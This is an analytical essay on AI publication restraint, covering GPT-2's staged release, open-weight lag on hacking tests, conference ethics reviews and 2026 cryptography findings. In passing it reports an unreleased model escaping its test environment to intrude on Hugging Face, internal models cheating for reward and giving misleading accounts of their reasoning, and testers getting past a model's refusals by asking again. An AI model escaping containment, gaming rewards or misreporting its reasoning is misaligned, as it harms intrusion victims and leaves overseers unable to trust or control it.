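The Hugging Face intrusion shows that whether a model is "withheld" or "released" can be a poor guide to who has a capability. According to OpenAI's own investigation, which Commey summarises, an unreleased OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards during internal tests was mainly responsible. The model reached Hugging Face's servers even though it was withheld from the public, while the defenders had to rely on a downloadable model. As Commey points out, this does not show that publishing the research model would have prevented the intrusion.

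Commey also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. But when the Brown students put their copy of GPT-2 online, everyone who could use it received the same substitute on the same day. After such a release, the advantage goes to whoever can put the model to use first. Commey allows for this in a separate calculation, in which both groups receive the weights together but need time to use them. With the other values at baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat a head start only if the defenders were quicker to use the weights.

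### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody knows how often criminals or foreign agencies steal models or build them secretly, so researchers instead measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the two on hacking tasks in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

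AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with about 20 machines and 32 steps, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations and they lacked active defenders.

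The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. At Commey's baseline rate of deployment, a defender who starts when the closed model appears has a 57% chance of finishing within the shorter lag if it lasts four months, and a 77% chance if it lasts seven. With the earlier lag of six to ten months, the chances would have been 71% and 88%. The deployment rate is an assumption, so these figures give only a rough idea of the drop.

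Other measurements mostly fall in the same range. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months before.

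When closed models improve as fast as they did in the spring of 2026, a lag of a few months leaves an open model far behind in ability. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The tests measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the best open model for hacking when GLM-5.2 came out.

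In July AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December one open model had largely done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's next model equalled Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that open models' lag had stayed roughly the same.

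Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted users on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On these tests, vetting therefore kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months. As precautions, Moonshot offered the model as a service before publishing the weights and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks, which test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

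The best closed models had improved by then. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete the institute's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved the hardest network the institute had built so far in every completed run. Defenders with full access to such models still have a lead over anyone who relies on open weights, but defenders without that access wait as long as the attackers do.

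The lag may also depend on what companies withhold. If rivals improve their models partly by distillation, a company that sells access to its best model helps them catch up. A lag measured while companies were selling access to most of their models could therefore understate how long withholding a model completely would delay rivals. It could also overstate the delay for a group that can steal the weights on the first day.

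Some organisations still have to wait after a model's weights are published. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors, which a state agency can buy but a small hospital probably cannot. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies in the same article that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

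## Did restraint become a norm among researchers?

OpenAI hoped that withholding GPT-2 would help establish a norm, since one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another publishes. If restraint became a norm, researchers should have written it down as a rule, changed their behaviour, and disapproved of colleagues who ignored it.

Openness was already a norm among AI researchers in 2019. The NeurIPS organisers were telling authors that they expected code, more authors were sharing it, and researchers complained in public when OpenAI withheld its model. Restraint had very little support of this kind. Writing for Lawfare that October, Rebecca Crootof listed only three documents that accepted limited release: OpenAI's own charter, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which OpenAI staff had helped to write, and a checklist from a European Union expert group. The AI researcher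 Stephen Merity wrote on Twitter, in a post that Axios quoted, "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing." Looking back on the year, CSET welcomed the discussion that OpenAI had started but acknowledged that the field had not agreed on firm norms.

### A review panel over dinner

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner at which members of the AI community played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. The panel had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough that people might misuse. The material under review consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model, according to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The groups at the dinner considered breakthroughs such as a video generator, a system that automatically found software flaws,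 and models that could hold a conversation or understand what they read.

The guests wanted the company to estimate how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources an attacker would need, and what people would lose if it delayed publication. They doubted that a panel could keep a result secret permanently, because another laboratory might be close to the same result and news of a large project might leak. They thought it more realistic to discuss how long to delay publication and what defences people could build in the meantime. Many also thought that a review at the end of a project came too late. If a team could foresee serious harm, it might do better to change or drop the project than to spend the money and then debate whether to publish.

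Afterwards the organisers polled 20 researchers, who split into three groups. One thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought that review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, organisations should follow common rules instead of each inventing its own.

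Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and the dinner guests were probably more interested in the question than most people. Even so, a majority for any one kind of restraint would have been hard to find among them, because two of the three groups favoured different kinds.

### What researchers told a survey

A larger survey followed from 16 September to 13 October 2019, between OpenAI's last two releases of GPT-2. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

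One survey question was whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, "should practice pre-publication review". The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that had some chance of doing harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change the outcome, for example by leading the authors not to publish part of the work. Respondents were told to consider how much of researchers' time this would take. Fifty-nine per cent agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

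A clear majority supported this modest proposal, though about two-thirds of the supporters agreed only somewhat. Under its definition, authors could hold the discussion among themselves and then publish everything. The definition required no outside reviewer and set no level of danger that would justify withholding anything.

The survey also asked what researchers must share. Each respondent saw three items from a list of seven. Of those asked about each item, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said so for the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share code, training data and trained models, but not required to. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

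OpenAI had drawn much the same line with GPT-2, publishing the method but withholding the larger models. Few of these researchers would have said that OpenAI had broken an absolute duty. Their answers suggest that critics objected more to OpenAI's stated reason and the publicity that came with it than to the missing weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. Respondents were more likely to work in universities (80% versus 68%) and had less influential publication records. Support for review was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. The survey is good evidence of what published researchers were willing to endorse in 2019, but weaker evidence of whether they would carry out reviews, which is much harder.

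### NeurIPS asks authors about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major machine-learning conference to require every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. The organisers asked reviewers to check that the statement was adequate, but would not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* reproduces the call.

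Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". Theoretical papers opted out most often, at 25%, but the other 75% did not, even though the organisers had said that very theoretical work could skip the statement.

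Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Word counts are crude, since an author who writes "we foresee no negative effects" adds to the negative total. But the imbalance is consistent with authors' incentive to play down harm so that reviewers accept their papers, which Ashurst and colleagues list among the rule's main problems.

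OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, about 26 times the average. By then, OpenAI was keeping the model's weights on its own servers. NeurIPS accepted the paper under rules that required authors to discuss harm, but not to withhold a dangerous model or release a safe one.

The separate statement lasted one year. New programme chairs replaced it with a checklist in 2021, after hearing that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. In 2022 the conference added a first draft of a code of ethics.

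The checklist is still compulsory. NeurIPS (2026) says in its handbook for authors and reviewers that a section on broader impacts is not required, but that authors should consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper. The discussion counts towards the page limit, so a long one leaves less room for results.

The code of ethics in the same handbook includes a rule of restraint. Models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards", and authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS will not accept research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. But the code's example of a safeguard is only a code of conduct for users, like the one Salesforce attached to CTRL. In the handbook, NeurIPS also asks authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. They can do this with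 some combination of descriptions, code, data, weights and computing details, so they can follow both rules and still keep the weights private.

### Which papers the reviewers stopped

NeurIPS also began an ethics review in 2020. Ordinary reviewers could flag papers, and members of a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed those that were otherwise strong. Of the thirteen papers they assessed, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, quotes the organisers' account. The blogger could not tell what criteria the organisers had used and worried that they might reject papers because they disliked the results. A reader commented that it would be ironic if the criteria of an ethics review were not transparent.

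In 2021, the NeurIPS chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. Their stated aim was to be "educational, not prohibitive". *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, were flagged by reviewers. The chairs accepted eight papers on conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one. They also rejected a paper from a separate track for datasets, partly on ethical grounds.

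| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors had to write | A separate statement of broader impact | Answers to a checklist, including a question about harm | Answers to a checklist |
| Which papers got an ethics review | Flagged papers with strong technical reviews | All flagged papers | Mainly papers that the programme committee flags |
| Rejections on ethical grounds | 4 | 1, and 1 partly on these grounds in the datasets track | Only for gross violations of the code of ethics |

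Few of these reviews were about whether to withhold anything. In 2021, reviewers flagged 52 papers for harmful applications or effects, 51 over privacy and security, and 47 over research integrity, including plagiarism. The ethics reviewers usually asked authors to think harder about a problem and add a discussion of it. They sometimes recommended restricting access to data or code, and a recurring complaint was that authors had described attacks on working systems without first warning the operators.

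Reviewers also disagreed about which papers needed attention. As an experiment, the organisers had two committees review the same 882 papers. One flagged 23, the other flagged 22, and only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the committees did better than chance, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time over whether it raised an ethical issue. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on generating faces and voices.

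Other conferences had the same trouble. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a conference on language processing, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to an ethics committee, almost three times the NeurIPS rate (NAACL, 2021). The organisers eventually rejected one paper that they had accepted conditionally. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they called the review highly valuable but very difficult to carry out, and concluded that a programme committee was "not the best group" to enforce ethical standards. They wanted as much of the review as possible to happen before submission.

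Meanwhile the pool of NeurIPS ethics reviewers kept growing. NeurIPS (2022) invited 328 people, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) thanked 396. The reviewers did not gain more power, however. They suggest changes, and the programme committee decides. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that the review is not a "disciplinary or punitive process". The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

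These decisions give other researchers little guidance on where the limit lies, because few of them are public. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers it flags, and an ethics review becomes public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release it. This protects authors from embarrassment and avoids advertising dangerous papers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), based partly on workshops the institute held with the Partnership on AI, had suggested keeping a record of papers rejected for their risks, with details such as the subfield and the authors' institutions.

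A conference also has little power to keep a finding from the public, because many authors have already posted a preprint. The official NeurIPS template for 2026 includes a setting for formatting preprints. If the conference rejects a paper, its authors lose a prestigious publication, but attackers can still read the preprint.

### Moving the review earlier

The Partnership on AI published its own advice in May 2021, two years after the dinner. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations:

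- Researchers should report what their work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing it used.
- They should make discussing those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project.
- They should praise people who point out harms.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have considered the consequences.
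- They should use a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The Partnership wanted authors to focus on the marginal risk of their own work, because readers would learn nothing from a hundred face recognition papers that repeat the same warning about surveillance. A small advance might need only a sentence citing someone else's analysis, while a breakthrough would need a thorough discussion. The Partnership also asked authors to report how much computing they used, for security as well as scientific reasons, since these figures indicate what an attacker would need to build something similar.

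Like the dinner guests, the Partnership thought that conferences should rarely have to withhold a paper if teams dealt with the risks earlier, but it gave no threshold for withholding one. It also admitted that the field had no consensus and that its own proposals could do damage. Researchers might resent badly designed rules, or treat a completed form as proof that their work was safe.

Early review has to happen where people do the research, but the Partnership found that in 2021 universities generally had no process for examining the wider risks of research. American universities had review boards, but these were meant to protect human subjects. Companies were ahead. Google had said by February 2019 that it would weigh possible harms before publishing its AI research, and by 2021 several companies had internal reviews. According to the Partnership, however, companies rarely published the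 details, so outsiders often could not tell whether a review covered effects on society or when it happened. Without those details, researchers elsewhere could not copy the procedures or check whether companies followed them.

### A ladder of disclosure

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a much more detailed procedure for one part of the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. OpenAI had improvised something like most of them for GPT-2:

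| Level | What researchers release | Nearest equivalent for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | The full release in November 2019, though without the complete training data |
| Public with redactions | The same, minus dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, with a recorded reason | The February 2019 paper, without the larger models |
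| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will repeat or attack the work | The larger models lent to four research groups |
| Delayed release | The existence of a restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen | Nine months of staged release |

Navaie also proposes that a committee choose the level. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They would have to record who might misuse the material and how, how plausible and serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure would work, which level they had chosen, and a date or condition for reconsidering. They would also sign an entry in a public log, which would list the kinds of material withheld without revealing their content. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee,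 at least half of whose members would be new.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not say exactly what evidence would end their restrictions. The requirement to name a date or condition would only partly fill this gap, because a committee could meet it by naming only a date.

Navaie designed the ladder to limit secrecy. Under the proposed code's first principle, safety researchers should release their plans, code, data and models before publication, and Navaie worries that an exception for dangerous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". Anyone who wants to withhold something therefore has to justify it, as critics demanded of OpenAI in 2019.

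The code is voluntary, and Navaie acknowledges that the first laboratory to adopt it alone could be at a disadvantage. Current practice seems far from meeting it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie judged that only one met a basic standard of transparency and that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie alone scored the papers. But alignment researchers study the dangers of AI, and if they had developed shared habits for deciding what to disclose, even a small sample should have contained some trace of them.

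### Did the rehearsal work?

AI researchers can enforce a norm when they care about it. In June 2020 a large group of them wrote an open letter against a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces, after a university announced that Springer would publish it. They asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper and had rejected it. The same summer, MIT withdrew a large collection of images because some of the labels were slurs. NeurIPS later searched submissions for datasets withdrawn by their makers, and under its code authors should now use such datasets only to audit or criticise them.

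These cases have all three marks of a norm, but the researchers were objecting to work they considered discriminatory or unsound, not to the release of a model that was too capable. On the release of capable models, the field has written rules, mostly mild ones, and authors have become used to answering questions about harm. Withholding became acceptable, but researchers did not come to expect it of one another. There is little sign that those outside the large companies began withholding models because of these rules and questions, or that their colleagues thought less of them if they did not.

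Companies changed much more. Anthropic, led by one of the people who had announced GPT-2, released Mythos Preview much as OpenAI had released GPT-2, starting with selected organisations and gradually widening access. Even Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in stages.

Some of this would have happened without GPT-2, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models to themselves. A decision that goes against a company's commercial interests is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to all its customers in April 2026 but chose not to for two months. The resemblance to 2019 does not prove that the GPT-2 experience led to this decision, but the people and methods overlap enough to make some influence likely.

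Those who wanted to practise on a weak model therefore got part of what they wanted. Companies learned how to lend a model, stage a release and test for misuse. The dinner guests had even considered a system that finds software flaws automatically, seven years before Anthropic had to decide what to do with one. They had also agreed that any restrictions should follow common rules, but Anthropic made its decision outside even its own published policy, and OpenAI ran a separate programme to choose which defenders it would trust.

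## Who should decide what is withheld

OpenAI alone judged how dangerous GPT-2 was, chose what to withhold and decided when to release it. Critics doubted that OpenAI could judge fairly, since withholding the model had made the company famous. By 2026 the US government was making some of these decisions too, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Officials don't profit from an AI company's secrets the way its owners do, but they have interests of their own, and they explained their decisions less fully than the companies had.

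### Did OpenAI want publicity?

Anima Anandkumar, who thought serious risks from AI were still far off, accused OpenAI on Twitter of clickbait for claiming that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who had previously run its communications, defended the decision to withhold the model with the reasons in the announcement.

In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that people at OpenAI often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and that GPT-2's fake articles might really have worried them. But he also thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to win attention for immature work and of playing up the safety angle. *The New York Times* had once covered its finding that a program trained on the wrong objective will learn to do the wrong thing,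 which did not surprise specialists. The big stories about GPT-2 appeared at the same time as OpenAI's press release, so Lipton suspected that the company had planned the coverage.

OpenAI emailed selected journalists about GPT-2 in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Such embargoes are routine in technology reporting, and The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* treated this one as a fairly normal way to announce a result. The article suggested that an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was much more impressed by GPT-2 but also called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought.

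The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but OpenAI had said openly that it hoped to start a discussion about publication, which requires publicity. Lipton rejected this defence. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI expected others to copy the model and only wanted to buy some time, Lipton replied that withholding this particular model achieved nothing and that a publicity stunt was a bad way to begin a serious discussion. Another reader, a professor at Northwestern University, thought the model was newsworthy because, although people who followed the field saw a routine improvement, everyone else was learning for the first time that a program could write long, coherent passages.

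Lipton's more important argument was that OpenAI was not special. He described GPT-2 as the kind of good mainstream work that any of tens of laboratories might produce in a month or two. He had himself trained programs in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He was right that others could do similar work, but OpenAI's short lead lasted longer than he suggested. Outside researchers could get the largest version of Grover about four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the Brown students' copy after six.

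OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it had no sales to gain or lose by withholding GPT-2, but the publicity could still help it raise money. In March it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld the model to attract investors, but the timing explains why outsiders found it hard to rule out a commercial motive, even for a laboratory that was giving its research away.

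### GPT-4 and the turn to commercial secrecy

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 as a paid service, and this time it gave competition as one of its reasons for secrecy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents many test results but leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the training data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment, though he expected safety to matter more as models improved.

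OpenAI withheld the working GPT-2 model but described how it was made. For GPT-4, it withheld the description as well. A fraudster couldn't use GPT-4's size or an account of its training without spending a fortune on computing. These details would mainly help rival companies and governments, so the safety argument for withholding them can't rest on ordinary misuse. It has to be closer to Nick Bostrom's argument that shared methods keep more rivals near the front and leave each of them less time to be careful. That argument is serious, but it implies that any fact that would help a competitor is dangerous. A company that accepts it will never find that safety requires publishing something it would rather keep secret for commercial reasons.

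OpenAI promised to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it would choose those outsiders itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published many of the ideas behind modern language models, but in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues that a paper should be published. The staff described a reluctance to publish work that would help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look bad beside theirs. One said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and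 said it routinely published them after giving the developer time to fix the flaws.

These accounts are anonymous, and the two sides contradict each other about the ChatGPT paper. If the staff are right, the company was withholding both new techniques and findings that a model is unreliable or unsafe. Withholding a technique inconveniences competitors and may slightly delay a better chatbot for the public, but users who don't know about a model's flaws may rely on it when they shouldn't.

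In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute was concerned that a small, privileged group was taking risks on behalf of millions of people who had no say. One of its proposals was for AI researchers to publish the results they expected before starting a project, as many psychologists do. The institute mainly hoped that this would make researchers think about harm early, but it would also make suppressed findings easier to notice. If a company had announced that it was comparing its model's safety with a rival's, people would notice if the comparison never appeared.

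### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Outsiders can examine what a company withholds and the downsides of withholding it, even though they can't know the company's motives. If the reason is safety, the company should be able to name a harm that someone would need the withheld material to cause. Model weights meet this standard for many kinds of misuse, and the details of an unfixed software flaw easily do, but a chart showing that a product gives worse answers than its rivals does not.

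A company that withholds research for safety has no reason to hide it from a competent outsider who can keep it secret. It should also be able to say when it would publish, because dangers pass when defences improve or when everybody has the same ability, whereas a commercial secret stays valuable for as long as rivals lack it. Of the signs that a company's motive is safety, a real loss of income from withholding is the hardest to fake.

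| Withheld | Harm the company named | Effect on its business | Outsiders who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger versions, 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | No sales lost, a great deal of publicity | Four research groups |
| GPT-4's technical details, 2023 | None tied to those details | Rivals learned less while OpenAI sold the model | Third parties, whom OpenAI did not name |
| Google DeepMind's papers, as reported in 2025 | None | Rivals learned less | None reported |
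| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Attacks on software | Two months without general sales, a great deal of publicity | Partners such as Mozilla, and the UK's AI Security Institute |

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview do much better here than the two cases between them. But losing sales for two months is weaker evidence than it looks, because restricting a model to selected organisations makes it more desirable to everyone else.

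A company can be right to withhold a model even if it also wants publicity. If independent testers confirm that the model can break into corporate networks, the company's motives hardly matter. Motives matter most when nobody else can examine the evidence, because outsiders then have to rely on the company's honesty.

### Models that only the company uses

While OpenAI was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2, people did little with them except study them. By 2026, companies were using their unreleased models to do work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude was responsible for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years.

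The Axios article of 24 November 2026 draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control. One cause was reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks. A capable model may learn to collect the reward by cheating. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the newest models reportedly wrote less of it and sometimes gave a misleading account.

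Some of the employees thought these problems could be solved. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A proposal between these positions was to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

Mills does not say what share of employees held any of these views, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the July intrusion at Hugging Face, carried out mainly by an unreleased OpenAI model, is public evidence for part of what the worried employees said.

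Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and added that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which might slow its releases.

Anthropic's point is right, and it limits what withholding can achieve. Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it, but does not protect against a thief, a dishonest employee, or a model that escapes its test environment, as happened at Hugging Face. Inside a company, a model may also run with fewer safeguards than the public version would have, because staff need to find out what it can do.

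Internal use also changes who gains from secrecy. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that a few corporate laboratories would keep the best AI to themselves, but a company would have gained little by keeping GPT-2. If a company withholds a model that can do research, only that company can use it, including to help build the next model. Delay is supposed to give everyone else time to prepare, but if the withheld model speeds up the development of a stronger one, they may be further behind at the end of the delay than at the start.

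The company's own staff are best placed to object, since customers and independent researchers can see the model only if the company invites them. Some employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An outside review would help with this, and the US government had already begun such reviews, mostly in secret.

### How the NSA dealt with academic cryptographers

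The US government had tried to restrain academic research on codes half a century earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had hardly any competition from universities. In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and MIT published new methods that let two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, and the internet later came to depend on these methods.

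Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001) describes what followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that discussing such work at international meetings might break the laws on exporting weapons. Martin Hellman of Stanford still gave a conference talk but, on legal advice, presented his students' results himself to protect them. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, which made it a crime for him to discuss his own invention. After protests, the government withdrew the order within months.

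The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought academics and an NSA lawyer together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group's 1981 report recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author could refuse. If the author objected, a committee with members from outside the agency could give its opinion. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints on research were unnecessary and would make civilian systems less secure.

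The arrangement depended on goodwill and could not restrain a fast-growing field. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish its researcher Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in the 1970s, to explain why cryptographers let as many people as possible look for flaws in their systems. Studying the cipher led academics to differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes, which they published in about 1990. The cipher's designers at IBM had known of the technique since 1974. One of them, Don Coppersmith, revealed in 1994 that they had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publication would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

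They had built the new cipher to withstand the method, so its users were safe, but people who relied on weaker ciphers got no warning for about 16 years. Putting an agency like the NSA in charge of publication is a problem because it has to protect some communications and read others, so a weakness that endangers the public may be useful to it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared,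 among other things, that China might steal the results.

*The New York Times* had reported a similar request three days earlier. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper's sources said that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would work closely with the agency. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had also told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. It is not clear whether Chen was responding to the government.

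The evidence for the NSA's request comes from anonymous sources. On 8 December the agency disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

On 5 December, the companies confirmed the findings in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They wrote that researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer encryption standards that the US government had approved to withstand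 quantum computers.

This is a better case for withholding than GPT-2 was, because defenders can use the delay to protect their systems. On 2 December the NSA and other agencies urged organisations to move to the new standards immediately. The companies had planned to move in several years' time, but brought that forward to the first half of 2027. The warning necessarily revealed that weaknesses existed, which may encourage others to look for them, but without it few organisations would have had a reason to hurry.

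On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a possible quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, thought such an attack would require astronomical resources. The company thus published a theoretical weakness, which researchers needed to study, and withheld others that affected systems in use.

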